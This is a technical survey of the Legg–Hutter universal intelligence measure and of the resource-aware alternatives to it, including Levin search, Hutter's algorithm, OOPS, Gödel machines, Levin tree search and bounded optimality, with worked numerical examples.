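# Universal intelligence and computing cost: the Legg–Hutter measure and its resource-normalized rivals

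## Agents, programs and the cost of a computation

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to anything able to act, such as a person, an animal, a chess computer or a learning program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula. An agent's score is its expected reward, summed over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

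That score ignores how much computing the agent uses to make its choices. If two machines do equally well in every environment, Legg and Hutter consider them equally intelligent, even if one needs a billion times more computing than the other. They accept this even for a machine that looks up its answers in an absurdly large precomputed table. Other people had already included efficiency in their definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) builds on the Legg–Hutter measure but lists disregard of resources as one of the measure's two major limitations, because an agent that needs infinitely more computing than its twin, and so would never act, receives the same score.

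Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews six definitions and says that no existing definition is widely accepted. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from Legg and Hutter's measure but treats an agent as an algorithm running on particular hardware, so the agent's measured intelligence depends on both.

### The loop between agent and environment

Legg and Hutter borrow their setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent sends an action to the environment, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then the agent acts again. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. The environment determines what earns reward, so "win at chess" and "find the way out of a maze" are different environments.

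Their example is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2). A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, and no strategy does better. Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%, so always guessing 1 earns an average of 18 cents a round, while always guessing 2 earns 81 cents. An agent that keeps track of past tosses will switch to guessing 2.

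The environment in this game is computable even though it involves chance. Legg and Hutter require only that a computer could calculate the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far, not that it could predict the toss.

### One policy, many programs

A policy maps everything an agent has seen and done so far to its next action. "Always guess 1" is a policy for the coin game. So is "guess the number of heads that has come up most often so far, choosing the lower number in a tie".

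Many different programs compute that second policy. One of them keeps three counters, adds 1 to the right counter after each round and picks the largest. Say this takes ten steps per guess, where a step is one elementary computer operation. Another program stores all past results and recounts them before every guess. After a million rounds, its next guess takes at least a million steps. By then it has read about 500 billion list entries in total, while the program with the counters has taken about ten million steps. The two programs make the same guess in every round of every possible game, so they earn the same reward. Legg and Hutter give them the same score because they define an agent as the mapping, regardless of how it is computed. The number of steps depends on the program, so a definition based only on policies cannot account for it.

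In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian draw the same distinction, between the agent function and the agent program, and add that a program computes a policy only when it runs on some machine. If the world changes while the program runs, a slow program computes a different policy from a fast one, because its action is to do nothing until it finishes calculating. They mention a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament. They call a policy *feasible* on a given machine if some program running there produces each action at the right moment. Far fewer policies are feasible than are computable.

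In Legg and Hutter's setting, the agent and the environment take turns. The next observation arrives after the agent has acted, however long that took, so the recounting program is not penalized for being slow. Ignoring this time is a choice about the environments as much as about the agent, and several later proposals in effect add a clock to the environments.

### Simplicity as program length

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by the length of programs. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other such machine when given a description of it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest thinking of an ordinary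 computer whose memory someone can extend whenever it runs out. Legg and Hutter choose one universal machine as the reference machine and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s, so the length of a program is its number of bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on the reference machine $U$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

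Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a string of a trillion zeros. A program that loops a trillion times and prints a zero each time is very short, since the number "one trillion" takes only 40 bits to write in binary. A trillion random bits normally have no such shortcut, so the program has to contain more or less the whole string. Exceptions are rare. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs shorter than $n-20$ bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. The definition also applies to environments, because an environment is a computable rule and so has a shortest program. The coin game has a low $K$, and chess against a strong opponent has a much higher one.

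Changing the reference machine can change the values of $K$, but only by a limited amount. Let $q$ be a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. If the old machine produced an object from a program $p$, the new machine can produce it from $q$ followed by $p$, so no object's complexity rises by more than the length of $q$. This bound is much more useful for long strings than for short ones. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, someone could design a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They ask for a "natural" machine that isn't designed to favour particular strings, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

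A worse difficulty is that no program can compute $K$ for every string. We can't run all programs shorter than the string and see which of them output it, because some will run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish these from slow ones. *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) gives the same reason, that nobody can compute the output of every program.

A short proof by contradiction shows that no program can compute $K$. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program is only a few lines longer than the first. If it is shorter than a billion bits, it has printed a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, a large enough number can replace the billion, which adds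 only a few bits to the program. It is still possible to find upper bounds on a string's complexity, because the length of any program that outputs the string is an upper bound, and a longer search may find a shorter program.

### The weight 2^-K

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, finds informal suggestions of this incomputability in work that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff was studying prediction. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, yet the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then 58. Legg and Hutter use this example to show that people prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff's work leads to a numerical version, in which an explanation with complexity $K$ gets the weight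 $2^{-K}$. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, and no computable explanation gets a weight of zero.

Rathmanner and Hutter use an argument from padding to explain why the weight halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose the world runs on some program of at most 10 bits and, knowing nothing else, we give all 1,024 strings of 10 bits the same probability. A program that needs only 3 bits accounts for 128 of these strings, since the other 7 bits can be anything, so its share is 1/8, or $2^{-3}$. A program that needs 8 bits accounts for 4 strings, a share of $2^{-8}$. The preference for short programs thus follows from treating all the strings alike. Solomonoff's full formula adds up these shares over all the programs that output the data, while the weight $2^{-K}$ keeps only the share of the shortest. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the resulting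 distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

For all this to work, the machine must be able to detect where a program ends. If every string of bits counted as a program, the two one-bit strings would have a total weight of 1, as would the four two-bit strings and the strings of every other length, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. The remedy is to allow only prefix-free sets of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits this version of complexity to Levin, Gács and Chaitin, in papers of 1974 and 1975.

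The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, and its weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The weights of a prefix-free set can never add up to more than 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. If you toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a given program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. No program is the beginning of another, so no sequence can begin with two of them, and these chances cannot add up to more than 1. Practical programming languages can be prefix-free too. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that the valid programs of LISP form a prefix-free set. The weights $2^{-K}$ add up to less than 1, because they include only the shortest program for each object and because some sequences of tosses never produce a program that halts. This bound keeps Legg and Hutter's score finite. They add up rewards over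 infinitely many environments, and if no environment gives more than 1 in total, no agent can score more than 1.

### Running time and constant factors

Kolmogorov complexity counts bits and leaves out time. A program that counts to $2^{1000}$ before it prints a single zero is hardly longer than one that prints the zero at once, although no computer will ever finish the count. An environment with a delay like that between moves would keep nearly all of its weight. (Levin complexity, a variant that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length, would charge about 1,000 extra bits for the delay.)

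Running time is usually measured in steps. Seconds are a poor measure because the same program takes fewer of them on a faster chip, so Schaul and colleagues propose counting processor instructions. Computation also uses memory, which they leave aside, noting that most of what they say about time applies to other limited resources.

Many theorems about running time show that a method is "optimal up to a constant factor". This means that, for each rival method, there is a fixed number $c$ such that the method never needs more than $c$ times the rival's steps, however large the problem. So if the rival's running time grows with the square of the problem's size, the method's running time grows no faster than that. The theorem does not limit the size of $c$. If $c$ is $2^{50}$ and the rival solves a problem in 1,000 steps, then on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the rival finishes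 in a microsecond and the optimal method may take about 36 years. Constants in $K$ need the same care. If a new reference machine adds 50 bits to the complexity of one environment and none to another, their relative weights shift by a factor of $2^{50}$.

A measure of intelligence can account for computing by weighting the environments, limiting the agent, or adjusting the agent's score. Schaul and colleagues discuss all three. Giving less weight to environments that are slow to compute cannot separate the two programs for the coin game, because they earn the same reward in every environment. A limit on the agent does separate them. With 1,000 steps allowed per guess, the recounting program runs out of time after about a thousand rounds, and the program with the counters never does. Adjusting the score, for example by dividing reward by steps, separates them within the first few dozen rounds,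 but it can also rank a worse player above a better one. With the biased coins, a program that always guesses 1 earns 18 cents a round and takes a single step, while the program with the counters, once it has settled on 2, earns 81 cents a round and takes ten steps, or 8.1 cents per step.

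## 1973–2004: Search methods that are optimal up to a constant

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a two-page paper describing universal search, a method that solves a very broad class of problems as fast as the best program for each, up to a constant factor. It works even when nobody knows what the best program is. The method is rarely practical because the constant is usually enormous.

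Universal search works on problems whose solutions are easy to check. Recovering two large primes from their product is hard, for example, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes such problems as inverting an easily computed function $f$, which means finding an $x$ with $f(x) = y$ for a given $y$. The hardest problems with easily checked solutions are the NP-complete ones. Levin defined them, independently of Stephen Cook, in the paper that introduced universal search, and nobody has found an efficient method for them.

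The search runs every program on the reference machine in phases, giving shorter programs more time. In phase $i$, it feeds the problem to each program $p$ whose length $l(p)$ is at most $i$ bits, runs the program for up to $2^{i-l(p)}$ steps, and checks any output. The step limit includes the steps spent on checking. If no output passes the check, phase $i+1$ restarts these programs with twice as many steps each.

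Suppose only two programs solve a problem, a 3-bit program that takes 100 steps, including the check, and an 8-bit program that takes 2. In phase 8 the 3-bit program gets 32 steps and the 8-bit program gets 1, so neither finishes. In phase 9 they get 64 and 2 steps, and the 8-bit program succeeds. A 5-bit program that loops forever does not stall the search, which cuts it off after 16 steps in phase 9.

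### The time bound

Phase $i$ gives each program $p$ a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of $2^i$ steps. If the programs form a prefix-free set, these fractions add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the phase takes at most $2^i$ steps. Phases 1 through $i$ together therefore take at most $2 + 4 + \ldots + 2^i$ steps, which is less than $2^{i+1}$.

Now take any program $p$ that produces and verifies a solution in $t$ steps. It succeeds in the first phase with $2^{i-l(p)} \geq t$, unless another program has already succeeded. The phase before was too short, so $2^{i-1-l(p)} < t$, and hence $2^i < 2 \cdot 2^{l(p)} \cdot t$. This gives

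$$\text{total time} < 2^{i+1} < 4 \cdot 2^{l(p)} \cdot t$$

For the 8-bit program above, the bound is 2,048 steps, and the search takes at most 1,022. Chedid repeats a proof by Solomonoff that has a factor of 2 instead of 4, because it assumes that the last phase gives $p$ exactly the time it needs. A machine that could run all the programs in parallel, without restarting them, would not need the factor of 2 either. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) gives the bound as $2^{l(p)} \cdot t$.

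The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest, and the factor $2^{l(p)}$ does not depend on the problem's size. If some unknown program factors every $n$-digit number in $n^3$ steps, universal search factors them in a constant times $n^3$ steps. We can already write down universal search, so in this sense we have a method for finding solutions to NP-complete problems that no future discovery will beat by more than a constant factor.

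The need for a check excludes many problems. A proposed solution to a logic puzzle is easy to confirm, but there may be no quick way to confirm that the puzzle has no solution. Hutter also lists matrix multiplication and reinforcement learning among the problems that do not fit the scheme. Checking a matrix product takes about as long as computing it, as far as he knows, and universal search would have to repeat that check for a huge number of wrong answers.

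### Levin complexity

A program $p$ that needs $t$ steps first gets enough time to finish in phase $i$, where $i$ is the smallest integer that is at least $l(p) + \log_2 t$. This sum is about 9.6 for the 3-bit program above and 9 for the 8-bit program, so the longer program finishes in an earlier phase. Adding one bit to a program's length raises the sum by one, as does doubling its running time.

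The Levin complexity of a string $x$ is the smallest such sum over all the programs that output it:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{l(p) + \log_2 t : U(p) = x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps}\}$$

Universal search thus reaches candidate solutions in order of their $Kt$, if the programs can read the problem and we include the checking time in $Kt$. It reaches the first correct one after roughly $2^{Kt}$ steps. A candidate that no short, fast program can produce comes late in the search, even if it is correct.

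A string of a trillion zeros has a very low $K$, but any program needs at least a trillion steps to print it, which adds about 40 to its $Kt$. The same 40 is negligible for a trillion random bits, because the shortest program that prints them is already about a trillion bits long.

Unlike $K$, Levin complexity $Kt$ is computable. A program that contains $x$ and prints it gives an upper bound on $Kt(x)$. Any program that does better must be shorter than this bound and must finish within a number of steps that we can calculate from the bound and the program's length. We can therefore find $Kt(x)$ by running finitely many programs, each for a limited time, without knowing whether any of them would eventually halt. The calculation takes time exponential in the length of $x$, though, so it is infeasible for long strings. Some later proposals use $Kt$ to weight environments.

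### The constant in numbers

When the solver is 30 bits long, universal search takes $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as long as the solver. If the solver would take one second, universal search might take 34 years on the same machine. The following figures assume a solver that needs one step, and they leave out the factor of up to 4 for repeated phases.

| Length of the solver | Factor | Search time at $10^{18}$ steps a second |
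|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 nanosecond |
| 60 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 1 second |
| 80 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 14 days |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 500 bits | $3.3 \times 10^{150}$ | $10^{125}$ years |

At 8 bits per character, a 100-bit program holds twelve characters. A machine a thousand times faster can search programs about ten bits longer in the same time, which is a little more than one character.

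These are upper bounds, and the search can be quicker if another program finds an answer first. The list of programs includes those that only print a fixed string, so universal search is never much slower than trying all possible answers in order of length. This helps if the answer has 40 bits but not if it has 400.

Search methods that are equally good up to a constant can still differ greatly in speed, as a variant by Li and Vitányi shows. Their algorithm, SIMPLE, lists all programs and spends every second step on program 1, every second remaining step on program 2, and so on. Program $k$ therefore runs $2^k$ times slower than it would alone. By Hutter's estimate, a 30-bit program comes no earlier than about number 32,000 in the list, so SIMPLE slows it by a factor of at least $2^{32,000}$, compared with $2^{30}$ for the search in phases. Yet Hutter points out that the two methods are equally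 good up to a constant. The search in phases is itself a program in SIMPLE's list, so SIMPLE runs it too and is slower only by a fixed factor. He still recommends the search in phases, "because also constants matter".

### Hutter's proof search

Levin's factor multiplies the running time on every problem, however large. Hutter found a way to replace most of this factor with a fixed amount of added time. His algorithm takes an input $x$ and either a slow program $p^*$ or a formal specification of the problem. It searches for proofs that other programs always give the same answer as $p^*$, instead of checking answers, so it also works for problems like matrix multiplication.

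The algorithm divides the machine's time among three processes that run side by side:

- A tenth of the time goes to listing all the proofs in a formal system. When a proof shows that a program $p$ agrees with $p^*$ on every input and never takes more than $t_p(x)$ steps, the program and its time bound go onto a list.
- Another tenth goes to calculating these time bounds for the actual input $x$, with more time for shorter programs and bounds, as in Levin's search.
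- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest time bound so far. It runs for 1 step, then from the start again for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up, until one finishes.

The total time is at most

$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

for every program $p$ with such a proof, where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound. The 5 comes from the doubling. The last run can be up to twice as long as $t_p(x)$, and all the runs together take less than twice as long as the last, so they take less than $4 \cdot t_p(x)$ steps. Since they get 80% of the machine, the total is $4/0.8 = 5$ times $t_p(x)$. Giving them a larger share brings the 5 closer to 4 but increases the other two terms.

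Those two terms contain the exponentials:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O(l(\text{proof})^2)$$

Here $l(\text{proof})$ is the length of the proof in bits. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ proofs of length up to $l$. The algorithm may have to check all of them, and each check takes time proportional to the square of the proof's length.

Hutter uses matrix multiplication as an example. The schoolbook method for two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes a constant times $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knew whether a method with $n^2 \log n$ steps exists. If one does, and its correctness and time bound can be proved, Hutter's algorithm is at most about 5 times slower than that method for large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method.

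Even if the proof for Strassen's method took only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which is wildly optimistic, $c_p$ would be more than $10^{302}$ steps. Strassen's method takes about $10^{17}$ steps to multiply two matrices with a million rows. The matrices would need more than $10^{100}$ rows to be large enough for the factor of 5 to describe the running time. Hutter calls his constants "tremendous", but he points out that the $c_p$ steps are needed only once if the algorithm saves its progress through the proofs from one input to the next.

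The method also depends on time bounds that are quick to calculate. For an exact solution of the travelling salesman problem, the best available bound may be the program's own running time, which has to be found by running the program. The exponential factor $d_p$ then multiplies the running time, as Levin's factor does.

Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless sequence of larger and faster ones. Hutter avoids this by considering only programs with proofs. He also shows that a single program can be within a constant of both the shortest and the fastest, so larger programs can save only a fixed number of steps.

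Chedid claims to remove the additive term. His version searches proofs in phases and, he argues, takes at most $O(l(f)^2) \cdot t_p(x)$ steps, where $l(f)$ is the length of the proof. I don't think readers should accept this bound for ordinary inputs. At time $t$ the algorithm considers only proofs of up to $\log_2 t$ bits, so it doesn't reach a 1,000-bit proof until $t$ is at least $2^{1000}$. His derivation assumes that the search stops before $t$ exceeds $t_p(x)$, which for such a proof is true only if the fast program itself takes at least $2^{1000}$ steps.

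### Reusing earlier solutions

Making the solver shorter also shrinks the constant. According to Chedid, Solomonoff proposed in 1985 that a machine should store its solutions and let new programs refer to them, because people don't start from scratch on every problem. A program that calls a stored routine is much shorter than one that contains it, and each bit saved halves the search time.

Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, turned this idea into a working system, OOPS, which he first released in 2002. OOPS solves a sequence of tasks and permanently stores each successful program. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and the other half on new programs, which can also call, copy or edit stored programs. Each program gets time in proportion to its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its instructions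 rather than $2^{-l(p)}$. While a program is still growing, it can raise the probabilities of certain instructions and so change how OOPS searches for the rest of that program.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks, but a short program that calls itself can generate all of them. With 71 instructions to choose from, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer.

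Schmidhuber then gave OOPS 30 easier tasks before the Towers of Hanoi, which were to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos, for $n$ up to 30. OOPS found a general program at $n = 6$ and finished all 30 tasks in about 0.3 days. Within about three more days it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi and solved every case up to 30 disks. That program has ten instructions, and the first three raise the probabilities of the instructions used in the program for ones and twos. The full program had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$, compared with $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ for the seven essential instructions without this help. The solver's effective length therefore fell from about 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, so that it took days instead of years.

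The experiment shows that reuse can work, but Schmidhuber supplied much of the knowledge himself. He wrote special instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of the pegs, and raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He calculated that, with only the seven necessary instructions to choose from, the solver would have had a probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which corresponds to about 20 bits. A well-chosen language would have saved about 24 bits, more than twice as much as the training did. OOPS also cannot choose its own training tasks, and solving a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task alone.

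Physics also limits the length of new programs that a search can find. Schmidhuber starts from an estimate that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about $10^{51}$ operations a second. In one minute, a computer with the mass of the Sun might then find a new 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps. New 300-bit programs would remain out of reach for centuries, so longer programs have to reuse earlier code.

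### The Gödel machine

OOPS stores solutions, but its basic way of dividing up time stays fixed. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that does the searching. It begins with an ordinary method for choosing actions and a procedure that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, what is known about the environment, the goal and the initial code. The program rewrites itself only after it finds a proof that making the change now has a higher expected value than leaving the code alone, which includes continuing to look for better changes.

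A Gödel machine's goal can account for actual running time, for example by adding up the reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded agent, would first go through a very long set-up phase, and an analysis that ignores constants leaves out the time this takes. A Gödel machine that started out with AIXItl could find a short proof that it should stop the set-up and press the lever.

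Using proofs also addresses a difficulty with applying universal search to agents. An agent would need its whole lifetime to test how much reward a way of behaving earns over a lifetime. A proof about future reward could be much quicker.

The Gödel machine's initial proof search is a form of universal search with its own constant, which the machine can reduce only after it has found a useful rewrite. Schmidhuber says that the constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far above $10^{1000}$. A constant of $10^{1000}$ corresponds to a program of about 3,300 bits, or some 415 characters. He proves theorems about the Gödel machine but reports no experiment with one. The machine also has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, however well it would work in practice.

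### Search with learned models

Later work replaces the preference for short programs with a preference that a model learns from examples. *Levin tree search* applies this to puzzles in which each move leads to a new position. A policy here gives a probability to each possible move, and the probability of a position is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. The algorithm in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) always expands the position with the lowest value of

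$$\frac{\text{depth}}{\text{probability}}$$

Depth replaces running time, and probability replaces $2^{-l(p)}$. The number of positions this search expands before reaching a solution is at most about the solution's depth divided by its probability. The bound holds for much the same reason as in Levin's search, which is that the probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1.

If a puzzle has 12 possible moves at every turn and a 20-move solution, a policy that gives all moves equal probability yields a bound of about $8 \times 10^{22}$ expansions. A policy that gives each correct move a probability of 90% lowers the bound to about 165. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) argues more generally that a better policy shortens the search. In *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) train the policy by minimizing the bound itself, and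 their system learned to solve the Rubik's cube in a few hundred expansions.

Language models can provide the probabilities too. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) studies what happens to Levin's guarantees when a language model replaces the universal machine, and argues that such models can represent distributions over programs that were previously impractical to learn. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), the positions are partial chains of reasoning, and a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next steps. The bound on expansions then limits how often the search must query the model.

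These bounds count expansions, and a single expansion can take billions of steps when a large neural network computes the probabilities. A learned model can greatly reduce Levin's constant, but the bounds leave out the computing used to train it, which offsets part of the saving.

### Constant factors in a definition of intelligence

If a definition of intelligence compares problem solvers by how fast their running time grows and ignores constant factors, nothing can score higher than universal search on problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Universal search is a program that fits on a page and contains no information about any particular problem.

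Counting steps nearly reverses the ranking. Suppose the answers are several hundred bits long, the best solver is a 100-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, and no other program offers a shortcut. Universal search then needs on the order of $10^{33}$ steps per problem. If the score is the number of problems solved per step, universal search scores about $10^{30}$ times lower than the solver. With a limit of $10^{18}$ steps per problem, it solves none of them. Even a solver that handles only one problem in a million would easily outscore it.

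How far universal search falls also depends on the period over which we count steps. If it keeps the 30-bit solver that it finds, it incurs the billionfold slowdown only once and can then solve similar problems at the solver's speed. After a few billion problems, its average number of steps per problem is within a small factor of the solver's. With a 100-bit solver, this would take more than $10^{30}$ problems. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to universal search, because the specialized solver's step count leaves out the work of finding it, whether by a programmer, evolution or training. A measure that counts steps therefore has to specify when the counting starts.

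## 1991–1997: The best program for a given machine

In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald count computing steps from when the agent starts running, which is one natural choice for an agent that has to act in real time. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same kind of environment. They count every step the program takes, because the world changes while it runs, but leave out the designer's work of finding the program. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of their first chapter, they wanted to redefine all of AI as the design of such agents.

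Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian defined it formally and proved that certain simple agents satisfy the definition. Russell argued for the idea again in his 1997 essay *Rationality and Intelligence*.

### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that AI researchers could aim for. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. (Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is.) The agent isn't omniscient, so it can lose a bet that it was right to take. It has to choose instantly, but choosing takes computation, so no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments.

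A *calculatively rational* program eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. For example, a chess program might find the right move but lose on time. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers usually designed calculatively rational programs and then tried to speed them up. They suspect this is a poor place to start, but admit they can't prove it.

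*Metalevel rationality* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 proposed maximizing expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". For each decision, a metalevel rational agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action. In chess with a time limit per move, it would examine exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in time. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. Adding another level to decide how long to spend on that question creates the same problem at the new level.

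Rough versions of the idea do work. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, describes a method that estimates which computation would improve the decision fastest and does that one first. He reports very good results from using it to control search in game-playing programs, where it spends little time on lines of play in which the opponent makes a stupid reply.

Under *bounded optimality*, the designer chooses one program, which makes all the decisions. Some of them may be poor, as long as no other program for that machine does better on average. Russell goes further in his later restatement and says that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. He argues that if an agent can't calculate what it should do, then the question of what it should do has no answer, and we can only ask which configuration would do best on average. This seems too strong, because an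 observer with a faster computer can still say which chess move was best, even if the agent can't use that standard to choose its move.

### The definition

Russell and Subramanian split an agent into a program $l$ and a machine $M$. At each time step, the machine passes the latest observation to the program, runs it for a limited number of instructions and sends an action to the environment. That action may be to do nothing while the program is still computing its choice.

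The designer expects to meet each environment $E$ with some probability $p(E)$. The value of a program is its expected utility:

$$V(l, M) = \sum_E p(E) \cdot U(l, M, E)$$

Here $U(l, M, E)$ is the utility of everything that happens when $l$ runs on $M$ in $E$. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among all the programs that $M$ can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M)$$

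Perfect rationality uses the same kind of sum but takes the maximum over all policies, including those that no program can carry out in time. Under the new definition, a solution always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about $2^{67,000,000}$ programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

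The score now applies to a program running on a particular machine. In the earlier coin game, suppose the coins land heads nine times in ten and are tossed every 1,000 steps, whether or not the player is ready. Over 10,000 rounds, the program with the counters earns about \$8,100. The recounting program can't keep up after the first thousand rounds, so it makes only about 2,900 guesses and earns about \$2,400. On a machine ten times as fast, both earn \$8,100. Legg and Hutter's measure ignores this difference between the programs. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring later combined a version of the measure with bounded optimality.

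The limit can also apply to memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's (1985) theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The memory limit changes which behaviour is best, as well as how well the players can carry it out.

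### Agents facing deadlines

Russell and Subramanian restrict the machine so that they can construct provably bounded-optimal agents. It has a fixed set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known *quality*, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time is up or the list ends, the agent follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished. Each decision is a separate episode and doesn't affect the next.

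In their example, a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it arrives. The last column below covers this case. The other two columns use a known deadline of 6 seconds and a penalty of 0.05 for each second of thinking.

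| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 a second | Random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second of running time instead lowers a program's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that time penalty.

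When the deadline is random, a sequence of procedures can be better than any single procedure. In the table, running the quick procedure before the medium one only ties with running the medium one alone. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30, while no single procedure would be worth more than 0.25.

Finding the best sequence by trying them all would take too long. The first step in the proof is that we only need to consider sequences in order of increasing quality, since running a worse procedure after a better one wastes time. That still leaves $2^n$ sequences of $n$ procedures. The algorithm therefore builds up a table of $S(i, t)$, the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$:

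$$S(i,t) = \max_{k < i} \left[ S(k, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1 - P_d(t)) \right]$$

Here $t_i$ and $q_i$ are the running time and quality of procedure $i$, and $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$. Adding procedure $i$ after procedure $k$ improves the action by $q_i - q_k$ only if procedure $i$ finishes before the deadline. For the quick procedure followed by the medium one, this gives $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.25$, as in the table.

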